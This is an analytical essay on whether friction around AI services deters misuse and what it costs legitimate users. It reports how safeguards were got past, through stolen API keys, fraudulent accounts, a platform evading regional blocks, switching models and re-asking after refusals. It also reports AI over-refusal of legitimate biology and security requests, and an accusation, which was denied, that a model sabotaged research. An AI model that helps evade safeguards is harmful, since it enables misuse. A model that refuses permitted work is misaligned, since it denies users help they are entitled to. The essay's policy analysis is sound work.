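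South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that people can now use AI to hack "with ease even without specialized skills". The attacks on South Korean banks are weak evidence for that. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker asked an agent to write a security researcher's résumé that listed an education at a technical university. If the résumé was accurate, the attacker probably already had training, and ARTEX may mainly have saved them time. Making money may have been harder than breaking in. CrowdStrike thinks the motive was financial, and the attacker asked for help finding groups that trade in stolen Korean data. But Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) relays a report that the files show no specific plan to profit.

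Other people sell ways round friction. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developers got past the regional block once for all their customers, who needed no technical skill and only had to find the platform and pay whatever it charged. The developers also arranged for a competitor's model to answer sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could not establish the customers' intentions. It banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

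### Borrowed and stolen access

A thief can skip sign-up by stealing an API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider. Anthropic found that criminals value these keys because they can sell them, use computing at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's name. One theft therefore gets round several kinds of friction, because the victim has passed the identity check, pays the bills, and is the customer investigators find in the provider's records.

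Attackers linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. In the cases Anthropic describes, the attackers stole the keys from its customers, not from Anthropic's systems. Stealing them required hacking skills, which rules out most novices.

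A novice with money can buy stolen access instead. Brokers supply stolen keys to resellers, who use up each key and then replace it. But buyers risk being cheated. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. This risk adds some friction to the black market, because someone who wanted the access for a crime cannot easily complain to the police.

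Organisations with staff and money can open false accounts in bulk and so get round usage limits. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. If Moonshot spread the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, about a quarter of what the volunteers in the Active Site trial averaged. A cap low enough to stop those accounts would also have stopped nearly everyone else. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that served Alibaba, another Chinese company, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

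Restricted models seem harder to reach. A Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen several providers' keys from one AI company attacked about thirty others in four days. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. The attacker was skilled but got only ordinary access. However, Anthropic can report only the attempts it noticed.

### Switching to another model

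A user can keep a convenient interface but replace the model it controls, which leaves the first provider's filters with nothing to screen. In the bank attacks, the attacker used Claude Code, but at least some of those sessions ran on Grok or on GLM, a Chinese model. Bot Mutiny points out that the published findings don't identify the model behind the other sessions. The attacker also used ARTEX, which ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached that model through a reseller. Many headlines about the attacks mention Claude, but it's unclear how much of the work Claude did.

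Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another attacker who tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex but ran the operation on DeepSeek. This attacker had also set up four other Chinese models. Anyone who needs only a competent model can switch in little more time than it takes to compare a few.

Switching models is a bigger loss for someone who needs the best one. Anthropic reports that a researcher planning experiments on bird flu spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with two of its weakest models, because its safety filters blocked the work on stronger ones. It estimates that the models mostly provided clerical help. The researcher carried on, but with much less useful help. Anthropic is judging its own safeguard, though, and not every switch involves such a loss. When the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's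 Fable model, the safeguards got in the way. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they considered the safeguards on both weaker.

Open-weight models put a rough limit on how long friction around a closed model can matter. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with earlier closed models, using 70 short hacking tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks:

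| Open-weight model | Short tasks | 32-step attack | Cost of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

The same long run cost about $85 with either Opus model. AISI concludes that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Friction around the newest closed model can always protect its newest abilities, but on these figures open-weight models match each ability after about half a year. The agent that solved all of RAND's hacking challenges used two models, and by June 2026 an open-weight model was about as good as the stronger one on short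 tasks.

The safeguards on the open-weight models barely hindered AISI's tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. AISI probably underestimates both models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. On the other hand, its simulated networks had no defenders, and its sample of longer attacks was small. The lag between open-weight and closed models may also have changed since the tests. AISI says it can't predict from these results how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump it saw in two closed models in April 2026. The results also apply only to hacking, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

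### Getting an assistant's help

An AI assistant can also help people past obstacles in software unrelated to its provider. Participants in the 2023 deepfake experiment by Mehta and colleagues often needed help with debugging. A beginner with the same problem can now paste the error message into a chatbot and get an answer in seconds, often for free.

This route is the easiest of the four and is open to the most people. It helps novices more than experts, who could have fixed the problem themselves. It may also help impulsive misusers if the answer comes before they lose interest. The assistant's provider can do little about it, because an error message looks the same whatever the user plans to do with the program. Anthropic discovered that Claude had written much of the code that the platform for life scientists used to divert biology requests away from Claude. The developers had described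 the job as dealing with excessive refusals. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a buyer who was supplying Russian defence customers, because each of the buyer's price requests and supplier searches looked ordinary.

An assistant helps least with obstacles that don't depend on skill. It can explain a form, but it can't supply a genuine testing accreditation or shorten a 24-hour wait. Skill requirements are therefore likely to weaken first, and the ReproBAIT experiment suggests that agents can sometimes rebuild software that its developers withheld. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on novices directly. A trial could do so quite cheaply by asking beginners to install a difficult but harmless program, giving half of them a chatbot, and counting how many in each group give up.

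### China's leaky firewall

Friction can deter people even when there are many ways round it. For example, far more people could get past China's internet censorship than do. Scott Alexander based his argument about trivial inconveniences partly on this observation, and political scientists have since studied it in detail.

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts writes that governments can censor information by frightening people with punishment, flooding them with distracting material, or adding friction, which makes forbidden information slower or more expensive to reach. She compares friction to a tax. People in China can reach blocked websites with a VPN, a service that makes their traffic appear to come from somewhere else, but only a small minority do. Roberts found that they tend to be younger, better educated and more interested in politics than other internet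 users. Many of the others see no reason to use a VPN, or don't know what information is blocked.

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested whether free VPN access would change what people read, in an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. Nearly half of the students who got free access never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites, which suggests that cost was not the main obstacle. The researchers then gave some students temporary encouragement, including quizzes with small rewards for answers they could find on one of those sites. These students began reading foreign news and continued after the rewards stopped.

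Free access alone had little effect because most students did not want foreign news enough to look for it. The quizzes showed them what was there, and some found that they liked it. A barrier can therefore seem to deter people who are really just indifferent, and they may lose that indifference once they learn what it blocks. This should worry a provider that relies on friction to deter curious users, since one popular post about a harmful use could spark interest as the quizzes did. The experiment is even less reassuring about motivated novices, who already know what they want.

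### Age checks on pornography sites

Laws requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages have led to both compliance and evasion on a large scale. Louisiana introduced such a requirement in January 2023, and more than 20 other American states followed. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used Google search data to compare these states with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states that estimates how searches would have developed without the law. An earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, reports that three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest compliant site had fallen by 51 percent, searches for a non-compliant site had risen by 48.1 percent, and searches for VPNs had also risen.

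How nearly those percentages cancel out depends on how popular each site was before. If people had searched for both sites equally often, the second would have gained searches equal to about 94 percent of those the first lost, but only about 47 percent if it had started with half as many. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, because regular visitors can go straight to a site. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, blocked visitors from many of these states instead of checking their ages, so part of the fall may reflect denial of access, which is a stronger measure than friction.

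In the United Kingdom, age checks became compulsory on 25 July 2025. Pornhub said its British visits fell by 77 percent, while Ofcom, the media regulator, recorded a fall of about a third in visits to pornography sites overall, according to Tom's Guide's *Age checks in the UK result in a 77% decrease in visits*. The difference suggests that many visitors went to other sites. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* also reports a surge in VPN use, which could make a British visitor look like a foreign one. If visits fell from 100 to 67, but 20 of the missing 33 continued through VPNs, the true fall would be 13 percent.

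In a survey for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026), 45 percent of 1,397 British pornography users said they had visited sites that didn't comply with age-check rules. They may also have kept using sites that did, since people often use several. Many visitors completed the checks. Ofcom's July 2026 report on age checks counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 online services in the second half of 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). That was 23 times as many as in the previous six months, though one person may have completed several.

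None of these traffic figures separates children, whom the law is meant to stop, from adults. An adult who objects to showing identification and a determined 16-year-old may both use a VPN, while a young child who stumbles on a site may be the easiest to stop. A large fall in visits could therefore come from a selective check that mostly stopped children or from one that mainly put off adults.

### Police raids on attack services

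Websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, known as booters, are closer to AI misuse because their customers want to cause harm. The attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters are wrappers in the sense used here, since they let people without technical skill carry out attacks for about $20 a month. When police close them, anyone who can't find another booter needs the technical skill to carry out an attack themselves.

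In December 2022, police in several countries took half the booter market offline by seizing 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters. They seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the effects using millions of attack records and visits to the seized addresses. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all those seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days.

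The operators recovered quickly, but most of their customers did not follow them. The revived sites looked almost identical to the old ones, yet had 80 to 90 percent less traffic. Customers had to learn a new address and trust that the police weren't running the new site. They had reason to doubt this, because British police had set up several fake booters. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the same researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that few visitors tried to hide their location, and takes this as a sign that typical customers are young and inexperienced.

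The total number of attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent after the first wave, but recovered within about six weeks as smaller services took over the business. The second wave had almost no measurable effect. If attacks fell by 30 percent for a full six weeks, the first wave prevented about 1.8 weeks' worth of normal attacks, or 3.5 percent of a year's total. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that a smaller operation in December 2018 also reduced attack traffic only temporarily.

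The operation greatly reduced traffic to the seized sites but interrupted attacks only briefly. An AI provider that measures only activity on its own service would see the equivalent of the fall in traffic and miss the recovery in attacks. Even a brief interruption can be worthwhile if it is well timed, and police tend to act before Christmas, when more people play online games and attacks increase.

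### When a leak becomes a collapse

To get past a barrier, a person has to know of an alternative, want the result enough to try it, and be able to use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of people know of an alternative, 40 percent of those care enough to try it, and 25 percent of those succeed. Then 3 percent get through. If someone publishes a wrapper so easy to use that everyone who tries it succeeds, 12 percent get through. If publicity then raises awareness to 90 percent, the figure rises to 36 percent, and the barrier has nearly failed.

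These factors affect one another. A wrapper reduces the effort, so people who care less will try it, and its users tell others. A motivated novice will keep looking until he finds an alternative, so only his lack of ability stands in his way, and a wrapper removes that obstacle. The Beijing students had the tool and could use it, but had little interest in doing so. The booters' customers were interested, but many no longer knew where to go. The bank attacker had a motive, a choice of models and a free program to connect them.

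A provider can push people to find workarounds by taking away something they already rely on. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), Hobbs and Roberts studied China's abrupt blocking of Instagram during protests in Hong Kong in 2014. Many users who had shown little interest in getting past the censorship got VPNs because they wanted their photos back, and the VPNs also let them read political material that China had blocked for years. Withholding a capability from the start is less likely to teach people a workaround than withdrawing it later, because they have not come to rely on it.

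Awareness may be the easiest of the three for an outsider to influence. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that such attacks are illegal. Earlier research summarised by Vu and colleagues found that demand for attacks on British targets stayed flat during the campaign while attacks on other countries kept rising. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, and the effect vanished soon after they stopped. Later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. In 2024 the agency also asked Google to remove booters from its search results, and they have almost disappeared from search engines. But customers can still hear about them in chat groups, and police seized another 53 addresses in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026).

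## What friction costs legitimate users and how to weigh it

Friction also slows legitimate users, who far outnumber misusers. Some abandon their task, find a less safe way to do it, or can't get past the obstacle because of a disability. Friction is worth having only if the harm it prevents exceeds these losses.

### Seconds multiplied by millions

CAPTCHAs are the friction with the best-measured costs. They are puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, the programs that open accounts or post messages automatically. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 online workers solve ten puzzles each and compared them with bots from published attacks:

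| Puzzle | People's time (seconds) | People's accuracy (%) | Bots' time (seconds) | Bots' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84 | under 1 | 99.8 |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81 | 17.5 | 85 |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81 | 14.9 | 98 |

People fail between 19 and 29 percent of their attempts at hCaptcha, while bots fail 2 percent. Per attempt, the puzzle therefore rejects people roughly ten times as often as the bots it should stop, a selectivity of about 0.1 at best. People can try again, though, and researchers' bots may be better than the ones most websites face.

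Some people don't try again. In a separate test, 174 of 574 participants (30 percent) quit before the end. They had to solve ten puzzles for little money, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would abandon a single puzzle on a real website. Participants who met the puzzles while creating accounts, as they would in daily life, were more than twice as likely to quit as those who knew the task was to solve CAPTCHAs.

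The burden also falls unevenly. People who can't see a puzzle may need an audio version. An earlier study summarised by Searles and colleagues found that audio puzzles took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for distorted text. Solving times rose by about 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 3.6 seconds longer than a 30-year-old. These averages leave out anyone who didn't finish the puzzle.

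Even a short delay adds up across many users. In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) timed 3,625 people solving Google's reCAPTCHA on a real university website. Ticking the box took 1.85 seconds on average, and people who also had to pick out images took 10.3 seconds. The researchers estimate that people worldwide have spent 819 million hours on this version of reCAPTCHA, worth at least $6.1 billion, and conclude that it has "an immense cost and no security".

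The worldwide total is probably too high. It works out to 5.8 seconds per session, but the university's users averaged 3.5. It also seems to be based on 100 million sessions a day for 14 years, although Google introduced this version only nine years before the study. Using 3.5 seconds and nine years, the total would be about 320 million hours, which is still a lot of time given that bots can pass the test.

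Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who ignore security advice are often rational. Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. A precaution that takes each user longer than about a second a day wastes more time than the attack, even if it works perfectly.

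Herley valued one hour from each of America's 180 million adult internet users at $2.6 billion. At that rate, if each user spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, it would cost $15.9 billion a year. He put direct phishing losses at $60 million. The comparison leaves out indirect losses, such as victims' time, which he says can be many times larger than the sums stolen.

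Herley's users would at least be protecting themselves, whereas someone who fills in a form so that strangers can't misuse a chatbot gets no personal benefit and has even less reason to put up with the friction. But misuse can also hurt people who have never used the product, so a provider can't judge friction only by what its customers would choose.

### Honest people's workarounds

People who lose patience with a security rule often find a way round it, which may leave them less safe than having no rule. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, collected 139 questionnaires about passwords and interviewed 30 people at two companies. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share may be higher. One employee, who had to choose a new password every month, said, "I had to write it down". Others picked simple passwords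 or numbered ones such as name1, name2 and name3. Adams and Sasse concluded that forced password changes weakened security overall, and that getting round one rule made people take the others less seriously.

Another employee used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong. Members of a laboratory might similarly share one verified AI account to avoid repeated checks. The provider would no longer know who was asking, so the friction would have taken up honest people's time and weakened the safeguard.

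*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. It found that people comply up to a point, after which compliance falls off. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, links non-compliance to a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

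If people have limited patience for security steps, the burden of a new step depends on how much they already put up with. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides, gives the examples of 30 minutes a day spent logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. Someone with a job like that may have little patience left for a chatbot's confirmation box, even if it takes only three seconds. A provider that tests each new step separately, on fresh volunteers, will probably underestimate that burden.

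### Researchers whom AI safeguards block

The best evidence on AI products concerns refusals and redirected requests rather than friction itself. But the burden on legitimate users is similar, because a researcher who can rephrase the request, or get a weaker model to answer it, loses time or quality without losing access altogether.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to an older model. In tests by The Verge, Fable 5 declined to describe a cell membrane or explain what causes hay fever, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题*, 2026). The older model answered most of these questions, so a student lost little. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected to frustrate legitimate users, but refining the filter first would have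 delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

Researchers in the middle of a project had more to lose. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes trying to rewrite salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity, in another programming language. Patro wrote a detailed plan, but Fable 5 immediately rejected it on safety grounds and offered to pass it to the older model. The rewrite eventually happened, so Patro lost some preparation time and whatever the better model would have added.

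In August, Anthropic changed the filter and reported that it now redirected about 85 percent fewer biology requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies the same figure only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. It also reports about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for software flaws. Interventions can fall because a filter makes fewer mistakes or because the company permits more, and permitting more may also help people who want to misuse the model.

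Professionals benefited less than students. Fable 5.1 still routes penetration testing and life-science research requests to a weaker model, and people who need the full capability must apply to a vetted programme.

Some legitimate users switch to other models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Pearl's *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (2026) reports that one user, Pietro Schirano, accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning research and built a tool that sends such work to rival models. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades answers about AI research when people use the model, but said it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills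 in training.

Legitimate customers lose little from friction if they can easily switch to a good alternative, even if Anthropic loses their business. But friction also prevents less harm in that case, because misusers can switch just as easily.

AI models also refuse requests from people defending computer systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2 percent of them. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about system hardening (making a system harder to attack) and 34.3 percent of requests about analysing malware.

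Explaining the purpose of a request did not reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers removed these explanations from requests, refusals fell to 13.7 percent, although some requests might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. A box that asks users to declare a legitimate purpose could therefore increase refusals if the model treats the declaration as a trick.

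The three models in the study date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague advice as a refusal. Their percentages imply that only about 130 requests contained such an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study also included no requests from attackers, so it can't show how selective the refusals were.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) comes closer to measuring selectivity, since its 107 tasks include both ordinary research and threats its designers constructed. When agents had to carry out the tasks, models refused legitimate research more often than the threats. Most refusals came from filters around the model. With GPT-5.5, for example, the provider's filter blocked 40 percent of routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4 percent after working through the request. The comparison between legitimate research and threats depends on how well the designers disguised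 the threats, because disguised threats are harder to refuse.

*BioTIER* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 models in which those that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. But it also cites research in which extra training reduced wrongful refusals without making the model less safe, so providers may be able to refuse fewer honest users without helping misusers.

### Putting both sides into one formula

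A provider can compare the harm that friction prevents with the burden it imposes:

**net benefit = M·d·(1 − r)·h − L·c**

M is the number of misusers, d is the share of them the friction deters, r is the share of those deterred who do the same harm by another route, and h is the average harm per case. L is the number of legitimate users, and c is the average cost to each. Herley proposes a similar test for security advice, in which the reduction in the risk of harm, multiplied by the harm, must exceed the cost of following the advice.

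A hypothetical service has 1,000 misusers and 10 million legitimate users. It plans to add a step that would deter 40 percent of the misusers, though half of those deterred would go elsewhere. The step would take each legitimate user one minute, worth 35 cents at $21 an hour. It would also make 1 percent of legitimate users give up on something worth $35 to them, which averages another 35 cents across all legitimate users. The total cost would be 70 cents per legitimate user.

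The provider could show the step to everyone, or only to users whom an automatic system flags as suspicious. Suppose the system flags 80 percent of misusers and 0.1 percent of legitimate users:

| | Shown to everyone | Shown to flagged users |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers who see the step | 1,000 | 800 |
| Cases of misuse prevented | 200 | 160 |
| Legitimate users who see the step | 10 million | 10,000 |
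| Cost to legitimate users | $7 million | $7,000 |
| Harm per case at which the step pays | above $35,000 | above about $44 |

When everyone sees the step, it stops 40 percent of misusers and 1 percent of legitimate users, which gives it a selectivity of 40. It can still do more harm than good, because there are 10,000 legitimate users for every misuser. Showing the step only to flagged users removes nearly all of the burden on legitimate users. More than nine in ten of the people who see it are still legitimate users, but there are only 10,000 such users.

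Showing the step to everyone is sometimes better than flagging, because it also reaches the misusers whom the flags miss. It prevents 40 more cases, but the minute it takes from everyone else adds $6,993,000 in costs, so it is worthwhile if each case does more than about $175,000 of harm. The advantage of flagging also shrinks if misusers learn what triggers a flag and avoid it.

Some of these quantities are much harder to estimate than others. A provider knows roughly how many customers it has and can measure how long the added steps take them. But it sees only the misusers it catches, and it can't see what people do after they leave. Even the burden on legitimate users is easy to underestimate, because a survey of current customers leaves out everyone who has already given up.

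The formula also doesn't account for how the cost is distributed among users. A cost of $7 million could mean 70 cents for each of 10 million users or $7,000 for each of 1,000 researchers, and a provider might reasonably accept only the first. An identity check can be similarly uneven, taking most people a few minutes but excluding those who lack the right documents.

### When averages mislead

Multiplying averages overstates the benefit of friction if it mainly stops the people who do the least harm. Suppose the 1,000 misusers consist of two groups, again with invented figures:

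| | Casual misusers | Determined misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 990 | 10 |
| Harm each would do | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Share deterred | 40% | 2% |
| Share of those deterred who go elsewhere | 50% | 50% |
| Harm prevented | $198,000 | $1,000,000 |

The friction prevents about $1.2 million of harm. The average misuser does about $101,000 of harm, and the friction deters 39.6 percent of misusers. A provider that used only these averages in the formula would get 1,000 × 0.396 × 0.5 × $101,000, or about $20 million, which is nearly 17 times too high. This calculation assumes that the friction deters about four of the ten determined misusers, when the expected number is only 0.2.

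This mistake can reverse the decision. If the friction costs legitimate users $7 million, using the averages gives a net gain of about $13 million, but the true result is a loss of nearly $6 million. To avoid the mistake, the provider has to calculate the prevented harm for each group separately and then add the results.

In the separate calculations, deterring every casual misuser would prevent less than $300,000 of additional harm if half still went elsewhere. Deterring 4 percent of determined misusers instead of 2 percent would prevent an additional $1 million. But determined people are probably also more likely to find another route. If nine in ten of those deterred found one, the friction would prevent only about $400,000 of harm in total.

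Herley describes a different mistake, arguing from the worst case. By his figures, about 0.37 percent of users fall victim to phishing each year, so a victim loses about 270 times as much as the average user. Experts talk about the victim's loss, but most people never experience it, so he recommends judging a precaution by the harm it prevents on average.

That works for a common crime, because there are enough victims to count, but less well for attacks so rare that nobody has observed one. In the example, ten people account for 99 percent of the potential harm, so the average is little more than a guess about those ten.

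### The missing experiment

No one appears to have measured both how much a given friction in an AI product reduces misuse and how much it hinders legitimate users. The uplift trials in biology and hacking varied whether people had AI but did not randomly vary how hard it was to use. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested how often 19 models refuse matched biology requests, calls it an open question whether refusal filters mainly impede legitimate research.

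A trial could answer much of this by randomising both access to AI and friction. Novices would attempt a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, such as breaking into a practice network. One group would have only the internet, another would also have an easy-to-use agent, and a third would have the same agent with added friction, such as a difficult installation or a 24-hour wait. Legitimate users, such as security testers and programmers, would do their ordinary work with or without the same friction.

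Suppose that in a trial, 10 percent of novices succeeded with the internet alone, 40 percent with the easy agent and 25 percent with the agent behind friction. The friction would have removed half of the agent's 30-percentage-point uplift. If participants were free to give up or switch tools, the trial could also estimate how many people the friction deters and how many of those switch to another tool.

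A trial would measure the burden of friction on legitimate users by recording extra time, unfinished work and workarounds such as shared accounts. These users should include older people and people who use screen readers, since a sample of young programmers would miss some of the largest burdens. The trial couldn't show how many people want to misuse AI or how much harm each would do.

Reproducing the motives of real misusers in a trial would be hard, because paid volunteers like Active Site's have a reason to continue that an impulsive misuser lacks. Paying people more also has mixed effects. When Searles and colleagues doubled the payment in their study of ten kinds of CAPTCHA, the quitting rate halved among people creating accounts but rose by half among people who knew they had come to solve puzzles. The organisers of a friction trial could randomly vary the bonus for success to see whether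 friction stops fewer people when they have more to gain, although a bonus can't reproduce a grudge or the fear of arrest.

The trial would also have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 40 to 25 percent, it would need about 150 novices in each group. If the friction reduced success only from 40 to 35 percent, each group would need nearly 1,500. At the Active Site trial's cost per person, even the smaller version, with 450 people in all, would cost more than $5 million if run in a laboratory. A hacking trial should be cheaper because it would not need one.

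Ethics committees might also object, since a realistic trial has to let people look for ways round a safeguard. The organisers could forbid participants to use other AI tools, but they would then learn nothing about displacement to those tools. They would also have to omit any workarounds participants found from the published results.

A provider could learn some of a new step's effects sooner by first introducing it to a random selection of accounts. It could then compare how many people with and without the step finish their work, complain, leave or later get banned. Unlike study volunteers, these would be real customers, including some misusers. The provider would need help from its competitors to find out where the people who left had gone.
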